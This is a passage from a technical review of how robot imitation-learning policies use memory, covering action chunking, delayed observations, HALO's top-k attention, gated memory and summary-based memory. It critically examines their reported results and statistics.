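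At short horizons, results were worse with 12 frames of history than with 8. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra frames added no more useful information but made learning harder. In one version of the block-pushing task, a longer context again favored shorter horizons, but overall success fell substantially. They suspect causal confusion, made worse by the simulator's plain images, in which different states looked alike.

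### The dispute over why chunks help

Zhang and colleagues found that executing chunks helped on Tool Hang even when the expert was deterministic and Markovian, so hidden human habits cannot explain that result. They attribute the benefit to stability but don't rule out other causes, and they agree that chunks can keep a policy from stalling when demonstrations contain pauses.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the results, one of which is that Zhang and colleagues used only 50 or 100 demonstrations. This fits the furniture task results, where a longer horizon also worked better with a Markovian expert at 100 demonstrations but not at 200 or more.

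The other possible reason is that the expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian. That can happen when an expert acts partly at random, because the filter then favors some actions depending on what came before. But a deterministic expert takes the same action in a given state whether the run later succeeds or fails. Filtering can remove states from the data, which worsens coverage, but it can't change the correct action in the states that remain. The small dataset is therefore the more plausible reason. Repeating the Tool Hang experiment with 1,000 demonstrations from the same expert would test this explanation.

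Chunking commits a policy to several actions and also makes it act on old observations. In concurrent work, Lazzati and colleagues separated the two by building delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from $d$ steps earlier, $\pi(a_t \mid o_{t-d})$. They also tried picking the delay at random at every step. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length or delay for each. Libero-90 is a set of 90 simulated household tasks, and the others are single tasks from the robomimic benchmark. All the demonstrations came from people.

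| Task | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A past observation can help a policy handle a pause by showing how long it has lasted. Suppose a demonstrator reaches a drawer handle and waits ten steps before pulling. During the pause, the current image stays the same, but the image from ten steps earlier shows the arm still approaching, and its distance from the handle shows how much of the pause has passed. On held-out Libero demonstrations, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. If the demonstrator were Markovian, the current observation should have predicted it at least as well.

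But delay did not improve these predictions most on the tasks where chunks raised success most. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that human habits are only part of the explanation. The evidence for this is imperfect, because a pause fills only a few frames and can determine whether a run succeeds while barely changing the average prediction error.

They propose two further benefits. First, older observations contain less of the error accumulated during the run. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove that if the policy predicts actions accurately up to $k$ steps ahead, the worst-case growth of error over $H$ steps is of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$, compared with $2^H$ for some policies that use only the current state. For $H = 100$ and $k = 20$, that is about 4 million instead of $10^{30}$. The bound is the same whether the policy acts in chunks or on delayed observations, so it does not depend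 on making fewer decisions.

Second, a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many delays. Using all of these delays resembles combining several models, which often makes predictions more reliable. This would explain why random delays did better than a fixed delay on the robomimic tasks. Random delays also matched or beat chunks on three real-robot tasks, with 50 runs per method. Those policies chose actions 15 times a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delays could not replace chunks unless the robot executed five actions at a time.

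The two groups agree that chunks help policies copy non-Markovian people, but disagree about long histories. Lazzati and colleagues consider history-conditioned policies typically very poor in practice, and doubt that history alone would provide the other benefits of chunks. A long history includes the old observation that a delayed policy uses, but also the latest frames, with all the recent errors. A policy could learn to ignore those frames, but cloning doesn't train it to, since they help predict the expert's actions in the demonstrations.

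Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task on Libero and on the real robot, whereas most of the long-context tests by Zeng and colleagues used at least 200. No experiment has compared delayed and long-context policies across a range of dataset sizes.

### Memory that allows frequent feedback

In the furniture task, memory reduced drift indirectly. The policy could judge how to re-aim a table leg from the current image, but the history helped it work out how far it had got, so that it could replan at every step without starting the same movement again. Frequent replanning then let it correct small errors before they grew. However, replanning more often takes more computation and, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes, creates more transitions between separately generated chunks.

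This use of memory needs different information from counting spoonfuls. A written note such as "one spoonful added" doesn't record how long the spoon has been hovering over the cup, and keyframes that arrive three seconds late would miss most pauses. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue for keeping raw recent images and testing every memory method at a horizon of 1. Their real robot needed only eight frames, less than a second of history, while a robot counting spoonfuls may have to remember the count for minutes.

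## HALO: sparse attention over eight minutes of robot history

A robot policy that must remember something for minutes has to find one useful moment among the hundreds or thousands in its memory. Shah and colleagues designed HALO (History-Aware visuomotor policy for LOng-horizon control) for such tasks, like switching on a stove, waiting up to eight minutes, and switching it off. They argue that policies with long memories fail for two reasons. In training, the policy learns spurious correlations between old observations and the expert's actions. In closed loop, a policy that attends to its whole memory takes in its accumulated errors again at every step, so the robot drifts.

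HALO is designed to address each problem. Training the policy to answer questions about the past should direct its attention to relevant moments, and top-$k$ attention should keep most accumulated errors out of each decision. HALO clearly outperforms dense attention, but there is much weaker evidence that reduced drift explains the improvement.

### How the policy reads its memory

A neural network turns each camera image into a single list of numbers, and another does the same for each past action. Every eighth time step, the system adds these lists to a memory with room for 192 to 3,840 entries, depending on the length of the task.

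The policy is a transformer with four layers of local attention and two layers that retrieve entries from the long memory. As in dense attention, the retrieval layers score each entry by how well its key matches the current query, $s_i = q_t \cdot k_i$. They then keep only the set $\mathcal{I}_k$ of the $k$ highest-scoring entries and compute

$$c_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k} \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_k}\exp(s_j)}\, v_i .$$

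HALO uses $k = 8$, and the policy predicts the next 32 actions.

### One relevant entry among thousands

Suppose one entry shows where the robot last saw a bottle of oil, and it scores 5 while every other entry scores 0. It then counts $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much as any other entry. With 100 other entries, dense attention gives it 60 percent of the weight. With 4,800 others, or eight minutes at ten entries a second, its share would fall to 3 percent. Top-8 attention keeps only this entry and seven others, so it gets 95 percent however long the memory is.

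*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this. If all scores stay between fixed limits $m$ and $M$, no weight among $n$ entries can exceed $e^{M-m}/n$, so every weight approaches zero as $n$ grows. In the example, the relevant entry would need a score of about 8.9 instead of 5 to regain its 60 percent share among 4,800 others.

Dilution would impair recall even if the memory contained a flawless demonstration. Errors in the memory are a separate problem, and their harm depends on whether they cancel out. If the 4,800 irrelevant entries contain independent errors of similar size, dense attention averages them, and their combined effect is typically 1.4 percent of one entry's error. But if the robot has drifted steadily to the left, the errors all point the same way, and dense attention passes on 97 percent of the shared error and only 3 percent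 of the relevant entry's content. Top-8 attention reduces the irrelevant entries' share to 5 percent. Shah and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for errors that persist, as drift often does.

Top-$k$ attention can also fail abruptly. Suppose the robot misses a handle several times, and eight frames of failed grasps now score 5.1. The frame with the oil bottle still scores 5 but drops to ninth place, so top-8 attention gives it no weight. Under dense attention, its weight would only fall from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. Drift can cause this kind of misranking because the policy computes its query from the current observation. If the highest-scoring entry records a mistake, top-$k$ attention can give that mistake nearly all the weight.

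### Training with a hard selection

Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the loss. A small change in a score usually leaves the top eight unchanged, so the gradient through the selection is zero. An entry just outside the top eight would get no direct signal that including it would have helped.

Shah and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to get around this. Let $m_i$ be 1 for a selected entry and 0 for any other. The network replaces $m_i$ with

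$$\tilde m_i = m_i + s_i - \operatorname{sg}(s_i),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ ("stop gradient") leaves a number unchanged but makes the training algorithm treat it as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the network still uses the hard selection when it computes its output. When it computes gradients, however, it acts as if the selection changed smoothly with the score. If retrieving an entry lowers the loss, training raises that entry's score. The gradient is only approximate, but it lets the policy learn what to select.

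The pseudocode on Shah and colleagues' project page matches their formula in evaluation, where it applies the softmax to the eight selected scores alone, but not in training. There it applies the softmax across the whole memory, to a one for each selected entry and a zero for each of the others. A selected entry gets only $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of an unselected one, so in a memory of 768 entries, the 760 unselected entries get 97 percent of the weight. The training lines are probably a simplification. If the actual program worked this way, the policy would train with almost uniform dense attention and act with sparse attention.

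### Questions about the past

Top-$k$ attention limits how many entries the policy uses, but the policy still has to learn which ones matter during training. Shah and colleagues visualized what influenced each action and found that a policy with dense attention reacted to the position of an irrelevant roll of tissue, while HALO focused on the oil bottle it had to fetch.

HALO gets extra guidance from questions and answers about the demonstrations:

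1. An object detector and a vision-language model turn each demonstration into text that lists objects, their locations and the robot's activities, with frame numbers.
2. A language model receives randomly chosen frame numbers and writes a question and answer about each. Without this step, its questions tended to concern the beginning of the demonstration.
3. Another language model rates each pair for correctness and relevance, and the system discards about 20 percent of them.

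This produces 20,000 to 30,000 question-answer pairs per task. In one pair, the question is where the olive oil bottle was in frame 58, and the answer is the coordinates of a box around it.

The policy then learns to imitate the expert and answer the questions at the same time. With $\tau_t$ for the history up to time $t$ including the current observation, $l$ for the instruction, $a_t^*$ for the expert's action, $u$ for a question and $v$ for its answer, the loss is

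$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi^{\text{act}}(a_t^* \mid \tau_t, l)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi^{\text{vqa}}(v \mid \tau_t, u)\big].$$

In practice, the first term is the absolute error of the predicted actions, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 1. Both objectives use the same image encoder and retrieval layers, so learning to find the frame with the bottle also helps the policy choose where to go. Unlike Sobol Mark and colleagues' keyframe selection, HALO uses the vision-language model only to prepare training data, so the robot doesn't have to wait for its output.

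Training on both objectives together gave 64 percent success on the object-fetching task. Training on the questions first and the actions afterward gave 44 percent, hardly better than the 42 percent without questions. Shah and colleagues suggest that during the second stage the policy lost what it had learned from the questions.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

The four simulated tasks are from ReMemBench, a benchmark that Shah, Jenamani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks*. The robot must fetch an object it saw earlier, return an item to the container it came from, put all the breadsticks in a microwave and close the door, or heat a stove for a set time. The policies learned each task from 50 human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent.

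| Policy | Fetch object | Return to container | Store breadsticks | Heat stove | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 26 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 22 |
| Top-8 attention | 42 | 29 | 17 | 37 | 31 |
| Top-8 attention and questions (HALO) | 64 | 32 | 26 | 40 | 41 |
| Scene Memory Transformer | 53 | 25 | 17 | 40 | 34 |

Shah and colleagues report 50 runs per task. A measured success rate $p$ then has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/50}$, or about 6.5 percentage points at a rate of 30 percent. The 95 percent margin is twice that, about 13 points. No single task gives clear evidence for top-8 attention on its own, because the largest gain on any task is 16 points, with a margin of 18.

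The averages are more precise because they combine 200 runs. Top-8 attention alone gains 9 points over dense attention (95 percent interval about 1 to 18), and adding the questions gains another 9 (about 0 to 18). Together the two parts gain 18.5 points (about 10 to 27). So HALO as a whole is very likely better than dense attention on these tasks, but how much each part contributes is uncertain.

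These intervals leave out random variation between training runs, which would widen them. But 50 test runs can only produce even percentages, and the table contains 23, 27 and 37. Shah and colleagues may therefore have averaged several sets of test runs, which would reduce the sampling error.

The Scene Memory Transformer uses attention to condense the entire history into a single list of numbers. It averaged 34 percent, slightly above top-8 attention without the questions, but the difference is well within the margin of error. A model can therefore improve on the standard transformer without sparse selection.

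On real robots, HALO succeeded in 55 percent of runs and dense attention in 36 percent, with 20 runs on each of five tasks. The difference is 19 points, with a margin of error of about 13. HALO did better on all five tasks, including one in which a person put some cups in a bag and the robot had to add the rest. These trials compared dense attention with the full HALO method, so they don't measure the effect of top-$k$ attention alone.

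The stove task requires the longest memory, with heating times of four, six and eight minutes. HALO succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for dense attention. The abstract by Shah and colleagues in the conference proceedings mentions only two minutes of past experience, while the full paper gives eight.

### Which entries, and how many

If long histories hurt mainly because they contain too much accumulated error, other ways of using less history should help too. Shah and colleagues tested several on two of the simulated tasks. Window attention uses only recent entries, strided attention uses entries at regular intervals, and hierarchical attention combines local and global attention. Gated attention uses the whole memory but learns to scale down what it retrieves. The table also includes the results for dense and top-8 attention from the main comparison.

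| Attention pattern | Fetch object | Return to container | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 13 | 16 | 14.5 |
| Strided | 20 | 28 | 24.0 |
| Dense | 26 | 23 | 24.5 |
| Hierarchical | 28 | 22 | 25.0 |
| Top-8 | 42 | 29 | 35.5 |
| Gated | 45 | 28 | 36.5 |
| Top-8 and questions (HALO) | 64 | 32 | 48.0 |

Window attention did worse than dense attention. It excludes old mistakes, but also the moment when the robot saw the oil bottle. Strided attention covers the whole run with far fewer entries, and it did about as well as dense attention. So using less history did not help by itself, and the benefit seems to come from selecting entries by their content. Better recall explains this more naturally than reduced error does, but reduced error is still possible, because a fixed pattern may remove some errors while missing some useful frames, and the two effects could cancel.

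The 11-point lead that Shah and colleagues report for top-$k$ attention over gated attention comes from comparing gated attention with the full method, which includes the questions. Without the questions, the two kinds of attention are practically tied, at 35.5 and 36.5 percent.

Shah, Jenamani and colleagues had developed a policy with gated attention for the same benchmark. As its memory grew from 1 to 512 time steps, its success rate rose from 16 to 42 percent, with no sign of leveling off. So with gating, the extra history added more useful information than harmful error, at least up to that length.

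Shah and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved entries:

| Entries retrieved ($k$) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 52% | 48% | 33% | 44% |

The paper concludes that a moderate number of entries works best, since too few leave out useful context and too many may add irrelevant history. But success rises again at 24, and with only 50 runs per setting, the pattern could be due to chance. By a standard test, differences at least this large would occur about 36 percent of the time if all five settings had the same true success rate. The sweep also stops at 24 entries, although even the smallest memory has room for 192. It therefore doesn't test whether success falls as $k$ grows toward the full memory, as it should if accumulated error is the problem.

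An additional experiment on artificial data tested whether $k$ should depend on how much information a decision requires, as Shah and colleagues expected, rather than on the length of the history. At a given length, success varied with the amount of information the task required but was similar across values of $k$. The results show that some tasks were harder than others but give little guidance on choosing $k$.

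Top-$k$ attention might also make training easier. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) bounds how much attention weights can shift when the scores change slightly. For $L$ entries, the bound is proportional to $e^{\delta}/L$, where the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most $\delta$. Selecting only high-scoring entries can narrow this gap, while a fixed pattern may not. That could explain why content-based selection beat fixed patterns even if the robot's own mistakes did not contribute, though the analysis does not cover robots or closed-loop control.

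A small $k$ isn't best for every kind of memory. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) stored 16,000 moments from 40 demonstrations of a two-armed robot handing over a cube. The memory contained nothing from the current run, so the robot's own mistakes could not enter it. The system recalled a sequence of actions, which a second network then corrected. The robot succeeded 69.4 percent of the time when the recalled sequence was a weighted average over the whole memory, and 47.1 percent when it was the single best match. Without the correction, the two methods did about equally well.

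Averaging the demonstrations gave the second network a useful draft because they contained many similar moments. But the history of a single run may contain only one frame that shows the oil bottle. Even with demonstrations, averaging lost its advantage when there were very many of them or when a script generated them.

### Better recall or less drift

Shah and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that top-$k$ attention reduces drift. The first comes from classifying the failures on the real object-fetching task. A memory failure means the robot retrieved the wrong information, for example by choosing the wrong location. A manipulation failure is an error in movement, such as a missed grasp. Compared with dense attention, HALO had 25 percentage points fewer memory failures and 8 points fewer manipulation failures. They take the drop in memory failures as evidence of better retrieval and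 the drop in manipulation failures as evidence of less drift.

On this reading, better recall accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The 8-point reduction is very weak evidence, since it corresponds to fewer than two runs out of 20. The two reductions also add up to 33 points, while success on this task rose by only 15, from 40 to 55 percent, so the two categories must overlap or use different totals. HALO also had the question training in this comparison, so even a real reduction in manipulation failures might not come from top-$k$ attention.

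The second kind of evidence, in the appendix, is the only direct measure of drift. Shah and colleagues started the policy and the expert from the same simulated situations, pooled the actions from their runs, and counted how often each range of actions occurred. If $P$ is the resulting distribution for the expert and $Q$ the one for the policy, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\tfrac12 D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

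where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. It was 0.07 for dense attention and 0.06 for top-$k$ attention. Neither policy had trained on the questions, so this comparison does isolate the effect of top-$k$ attention.

But the difference is small, and Shah and colleagues give no margin of error. Because the figures are rounded, the true gap between the two measurements could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.02. The measure also ignores the order of actions. If the expert moves left and then right, and the policy moves right and then left, the divergence is zero because their action counts are the same, even though the robot may have ended up in the wrong place.

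Most importantly, poor recall can also raise the divergence. A robot that forgets where the oil bottle is will search in the wrong place and so take actions the expert would not have taken, even if its movements are flawless. Better recall should therefore lower the divergence, as should less accumulated error.

Other studies of long histories don't isolate the cause of failure either. Dashora and colleagues found that a diffusion policy given every past frame never succeeded on their memory tasks. They blame both spurious correlations and unfamiliar histories, which compounding error makes worse, but total failure doesn't show how much each contributes.

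*Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah et al., 2026), whose second author also led the work on HALO, provides the strongest evidence against blaming dense attention itself. In one version of its system, 256 learned queries attend to the entire history of images, actions and arm positions, and the results go to a large pretrained robot policy. When the memory learned only from the expert's actions, average success on nine simulated tasks was 50.8 percent. When it first learned to reconstruct that history and estimate the task's progress, and then trained together with the policy, success was 72.7 percent.

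Both cases used dense attention, and in both the robot's own errors entered the memory during runs. With 100 runs per task, the 22-point difference is far too large to be sampling error. At least part of the problem with dense attention therefore came from how the memory had learned what to keep.

On one task, the robot had to uncover blocks in an order that only the first frames revealed. The pretrained memory attended to those frames, while the memory trained only on the expert's actions attended mostly to past arm positions, so the two differed in what they recalled. Adding past actions to a memory of past images also raised average success from 60.6 to 68.4 percent, so the robot's record of its own actions did more good than harm. But Wu and colleagues did not test top-$k$ attention in this system, and compressing the history into 256 vectors may itself filter out some errors.

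Their results also complicate HALO's finding that separate pretraining hardly helps. The two systems differ in many ways, including what the memory learns first, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

To separate recall from accumulated error, researchers could give the same policy histories that contain the same facts but different amounts of error. In the container task, for example, they could proceed as follows:

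1. Train several policies with dense attention and several with top-8 attention on the same demonstrations, without the questions.
2. Reset the simulator to the moment when the robot must choose between two plates, so that the current observation is always the same.
3. Load either a clean history from a demonstration or a history from a policy's own run, with mistakes that the robot later corrected. Both histories have the same length and show the same original plate.
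4. Record which plate the policy chooses and how far its next movements are from the expert's.

If top-8 attention has as large a lead with clean histories as with error-filled ones, it works by improving recall. If the lead appears mainly with error-filled histories, it works by protecting the policy from accumulated error. It helps to record both which plate the robot chooses and how it moves, because errors in memory could make it forget which plate is right, move badly toward the right one, or both.

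A simpler test would add the missing fact to the instruction, for example by naming the correct plate, and then compare the policies in closed loop. Sobol Mark and colleagues did something similar with an "oracle" policy that received the true count of completed steps. If top-8 attention lost its lead in this test, the lead probably came from better recall. Otherwise, it would have to come from something else, such as less drift or easier training.

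Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, have already built most of the setup for the first experiment. They studied a trained policy called Mem-0 on a simulated task in which the robot must return a block to its original tray. They created pairs of histories with different original trays, then swapped the memories while keeping the policy's other inputs identical.

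The swap changed the robot's actions in all 64 pairs. The policy chose the correct tray in 72.9 percent of decisions, but every decision was correct in only 20 pairs. It had succeeded in all 20 ordinary runs before the test. A policy can therefore have a high success rate and respond to changes in its history without using its memory reliably.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen also varied an irrelevant part of the history. They kept the original tray the same and included one of two harmless detours in the robot's path. The policy chose correctly 75.3 percent of the time with one detour and 75.7 percent with the other. Replacing the detours with mistakes that the robot had corrected, and testing both dense and top-8 policies, would measure the effect that Shah and colleagues propose. Simulation is better for this test because when Zhang, Xiang and Chen repeated the memory swap on a real robot, randomness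 in the policy's choice of actions changed the joint positions about nine times as much as the swap did.

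## Learning when to ignore memory

Top-$k$ attention limits how many past moments can affect an action, but some always do. In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a policy that can switch its memory off. For much of a task, the current image is enough to choose the next action. For example, a robot carrying a spoonful of sugar to a cup doesn't need the count of earlier spoonfuls until the spoon is empty.

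### An on-off gate

The policy is a diffusion policy built on a transformer. In the standard setup, its memory holds the last 120 actions and 15 images from the same period. Dense attention combines these entries into a vector $c_t$. The network adds $c_t$ to $z_t$, the features from which it computes the next actions, but only if the gate $\mu_t$ is on:

$$\bar z_t = z_t + \mu_t c_t, \qquad \mu_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(\phi(I_t, P_t)) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

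Here $\phi$ is a small network that receives only the current image $I_t$ and the robot's current position $P_t$, and $\sigma$ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1.

While the gate is off, the policy acts as if it had no memory, so a mistake the robot has already corrected doesn't affect its next action, even if that mistake is still in the 120-step window. When the gate turns on, the policy uses the whole window again, including any mistakes in it. The gate therefore limits how often old errors can affect an action, but not how many can do so at once.

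### Why the gate needs held-out data

When Gao and colleagues trained the gate together with the policy, the gate tended to stay open all the time. Extra input lets a network fit its training demonstrations more closely, if only by memorizing them, so the training loss favors an open gate even where the history is useless. They also tried penalizing memory use, but a small penalty had too little effect, and a large one shut the gate even in tasks that required memory.

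Their solution, which they call calibration, compares errors on demonstrations that the policies have not trained on:

1. They divide the demonstrations into a training set and a validation set. On the training set, they train one policy with the gate always off and another with it always on.
2. Both policies predict actions for the validation set. At each time step $t$, this gives an average error $\delta_t$ without memory and $\delta_t^{\text{mem}}$ with it.
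3. They label a step as needing memory if $\delta_t > 10\,\delta_t^{\text{mem}}$, and train the gate to predict these labels from the current observation.
4. They freeze the gate and train a new policy on all the demonstrations.

Suppose memory lowers the training error at some step from 0.010 to 0.002, but only because the policy has memorized the demonstrations. On the validation set, the error might be 0.010 without memory and 0.011 with it, so the gate learns to stay off. At a step where the robot must choose among four bins, the validation error might be 0.30 without memory and 0.01 with it, so the gate learns to turn on.

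In Match Color, a simulated robot lifts a cube from one of four colored bins, the simulator shuffles the colors, and the robot must put the cube in the bin that now has the original color. The gate was off 73 percent of the time. In Iterative Pushing, the robot gets six attempts to push a cube with unknown friction into a target area, adjusting its speed after each. The gate was off 58 percent of the time in this task.

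Held-out demonstrations reveal memorization, but they come from the expert and contain none of the policy's own mistakes. A policy can therefore score well on them by using a shortcut that works on the expert's histories. In the Grand Theft Auto V experiment, the policy with history predicted held-out driving better than the policy without it, but crashed more often.

The strict threshold gives some protection, because a shortcut must cut the error tenfold to open the gate. In the earlier stop-and-go driving example, knowing the last action reduced the loss about sevenfold, so the same threshold applied to that loss would keep the gate closed. But at 50 frames a second instead of 10, copying the last action would reduce the loss about 27-fold, and the gate would open. Calibrating on the policy's own runs, with expert labels as in DAgger, would be a better safeguard, but it requires an expert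 who is available to label them.

### Noise on remembered actions

In closed loop, the policy's past actions contain small errors that the demonstrations lack. To keep the policy from depending on exact values, Gao and colleagues add noise to the remembered actions. When the actions being generated are at noise level $k$, the remembered actions are at level $k-1$, which is slightly cleaner. Early denoising steps therefore use very noisy remembered actions, and the last step uses clean ones. The schedule is the same in training and when the robot acts.

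They compared this schedule with three alternatives on Iterative Pushing and concluded that it made the policy more robust. Without noise, the policy relied too much on clean histories. Adding random amounts of noise during both training and use can hide information the policy needs. Adding it only during training creates a mismatch, because the policy then acts on cleaner histories than it trained on.

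Noise added to remembered actions changes only the record, unlike noise injected while the expert acts, which changes where the robot goes. The policy may learn to tolerate errors in the record, but it gets no examples of new situations or how to recover from them. The past images also stay the same, whereas a real mistake, such as a spill, usually shows up in them.

### What the gate contributes

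On three robomimic tasks that need almost no memory, most policies with long histories did worse than policies without them. The gated policy remained competitive because its gate was almost always off.

On memory tasks, Gao and colleagues report an average improvement of 30.1 percent over other long-history policies. An ordinary diffusion policy with a long history was already enough for the simplest tasks and succeeded every time in Match Color. In one harder task, a real robot gets three attempts to slide an object across a surface of unknown friction so that it stops between two lines, and the last two must succeed. The ordinary policy succeeded in 5 percent of these runs without history and 20 percent with a long history of images.

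When that policy also received its past arm positions, it jittered severely and never succeeded. Gao and colleagues attribute this to real-world noise, which made the recorded positions differ from those in the demonstrations. The policy did better without this information, which suggests that the record of its own past positions was harming it.

Gao and colleagues write on their project page that adding the gate does not significantly improve performance on most memory tasks. The attention design and the noise probably account for more of the gain. In Iterative Pushing, their policy also had twice as much history as its competitors, which got worse when given that much. The gate helps most in tasks that require precise movements and have too few demonstrations, such as Tool Hang. Gao and colleagues recommend training without a gate first, since calibration takes a lot of compute. For Iterative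 Pushing, it took 15.6 GPU-hours on top of 31.2 for the final policy.

These results measure final success, not drift. In one real-robot task, a person disturbed the scene by tipping over a cup, and the robot had to set it upright and return it to its starting place. But the demonstrations included tipped cups, and the gate was always on, so this test provides little evidence about the gate or about unfamiliar mistakes.

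### Ten minutes of dense attention

Gao and colleagues also made a version of Match Color in which the original colors disappear 5 to 600 seconds before the final ones appear. The memory held up to 6,000 images and 6,000 actions. After training on 500 demonstrations, the policy, using ordinary cross-attention with no top-$k$ selection, succeeded in 99.0 percent of runs, so a long memory doesn't have to be sparse. In Shah and colleagues' stove task, by contrast, dense attention over up to eight minutes of history succeeded in only 8 of 20 runs.

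One entry among 12,000 needs a score about 9.4 higher than the others to get half the attention weight. A network can learn such a gap, but it may not need one this large here. The robot barely moves while it waits, so the irrelevant entries are nearly identical and add almost the same vector to every decision, which the network can learn to discount. If the robot spent eight minutes cooking instead, the vector they add would keep changing.

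The robot also makes few mistakes while standing still, so the experiment doesn't test a memory full of the policy's own errors. It is still good evidence that dense attention can find one fact in a very long memory.

### Summaries in words

A written summary can leave mistakes out of memory. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) combines such a summary with a short video memory in a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A high-level policy receives the current image and its previous summary, then writes a new summary and the next subtask, such as "pick up bowl". A low-level policy turns the subtask and recent images into movements. The images go back at most 54 seconds, while the summary covers tasks of up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen.

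A language model wrote the training summaries from a list of the subtasks in each demonstration, marked as successes or failures, and kept only what later steps would need. Torne and colleagues found that a plain log of all past subtasks worked significantly worse. Demonstrators usually succeed at the first attempt, so "pick up bowl" normally appears once in a training log. If the robot misses the bowl three times, the instruction appears repeatedly, and the log no longer resembles the training data. The summary, however, stays the same until the robot has the bowl.

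This supports the view that a record of failures can harm a policy. The evidence is indirect, because the log had a maximum length and may also have lost useful facts. The experiments measured progress on whole tasks, with ten runs per policy and task, but did not measure how each repeated entry changed the next decision.

Failures kept in the video memory turned out to be useful. In one task, the robot had to pick up a chopstick from a table of unfamiliar height, and in another it had to open a refrigerator without knowing which way the door opened. The training data included human corrections, and the failed attempts before them stayed in memory. The policy learned to change its approach after a failure, while a memoryless policy trained on the same corrections was much less effective. These tasks test recovery from the policy's own mistakes, but not gradual drift. The results suggest that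 remembering a mistake can help if the training data show what to do next.

Physical Intelligence warns that poorly designed memory can cause causal confusion. But Torne and colleagues' system, which has memory and no gate, matched the company's memoryless policy on difficult tasks that didn't need memory. They credit their varied pretraining data, which included earlier policies' runs and human corrections. When they added the video memory only in the last stage of training, the system did noticeably worse on memory tasks.

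The high-level model in *MemER* remembers keyframes instead of text and runs about once a second. It cannot delete images, so a badly chosen one stays in memory. The conference version, *Scaling up Memory for Robotic Control via Experience Retrieval*, reports better task performance than earlier methods on three real tasks that require minutes of memory, but this comparison does not measure drift.

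### Learned summaries

Dashora and colleagues use a vision-language model only during training, to mark the parts of past and current images that matter for the task. An encoder learns to compress the history into a short list of numbers, called the workspace token, from which another network must reconstruct the marked parts. The policy receives recent tokens instead of images. It plans its next actions in 49 milliseconds, compared with 41 for a memoryless policy and 302 for their keyframe policy.

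The method beat keyframes on final success, and Dashora and colleagues also sorted the failures into memory errors and control errors. In one task, the robot had to lift a bar, find its balance point, and lift it again there. Memory errors caused 88 percent of the memoryless policy's failures. The policies with plain history or keyframes failed only through control errors, which suggests that the extra images interfered with movement. But in a separate test, a keyframe policy given perfectly timed keyframes while acting succeeded about 96 percent of the time, so late or missing keyframes may cause some of the bad movements. None of these tests measured how far the robot drifted.

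*DSSP* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the entire history with Mamba, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in a fixed-size state. During training, the compressed history must also help predict the next observation. The policy averaged 62.3 percent on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for the best alternative. On three real tasks, it averaged 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for DP3, a diffusion policy without long-term memory.

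In six long simulated tasks, the effect of history depended on the encoder. With Mamba, success rose from 53.0 percent with 10 steps of history to 60.0 percent with 20 steps and 71.3 percent with the full history. With a transformer, success was 68.0, 61.8 and 66.0 percent at the same three lengths. The best Mamba result is 3.3 points above the best transformer result, which is within the margin of error for 600 runs each.

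Guan and colleagues also tested the effect of a disturbance directly by adding random noise to the features of the last three observations. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Noise level | DP3 | DSSP, short history | DSSP, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| 0.05 | 43.0 | 41.7 | 52.3 |
| 0.10 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 37.0 |
| 0.15 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 20.8 |

The full-history policy outperformed the short-history version at every noise level. But between no noise and the highest level, it lost 50.5 percentage points, about as many as the short-history version, which lost 48.7. The test shows that a good memory can partly make up for noisy recent observations. Because the noise affected only those observations, the effect of a bad memory remains untested.

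Lei and colleagues compress older observations into a few vectors and keep the two latest unchanged. On one kitchen task, their policy succeeded 58.3 percent of the time. Policies with past-token prediction and contexts of 4 to 128 steps succeeded between 40.4 and 49.6 percent of the time, with the lowest result at 128. On a real robot, the compressed memory raised success from 37 to 67 percent over 30 trials. They also checked how well the memory preserved the start of a run, but did not measure drift.

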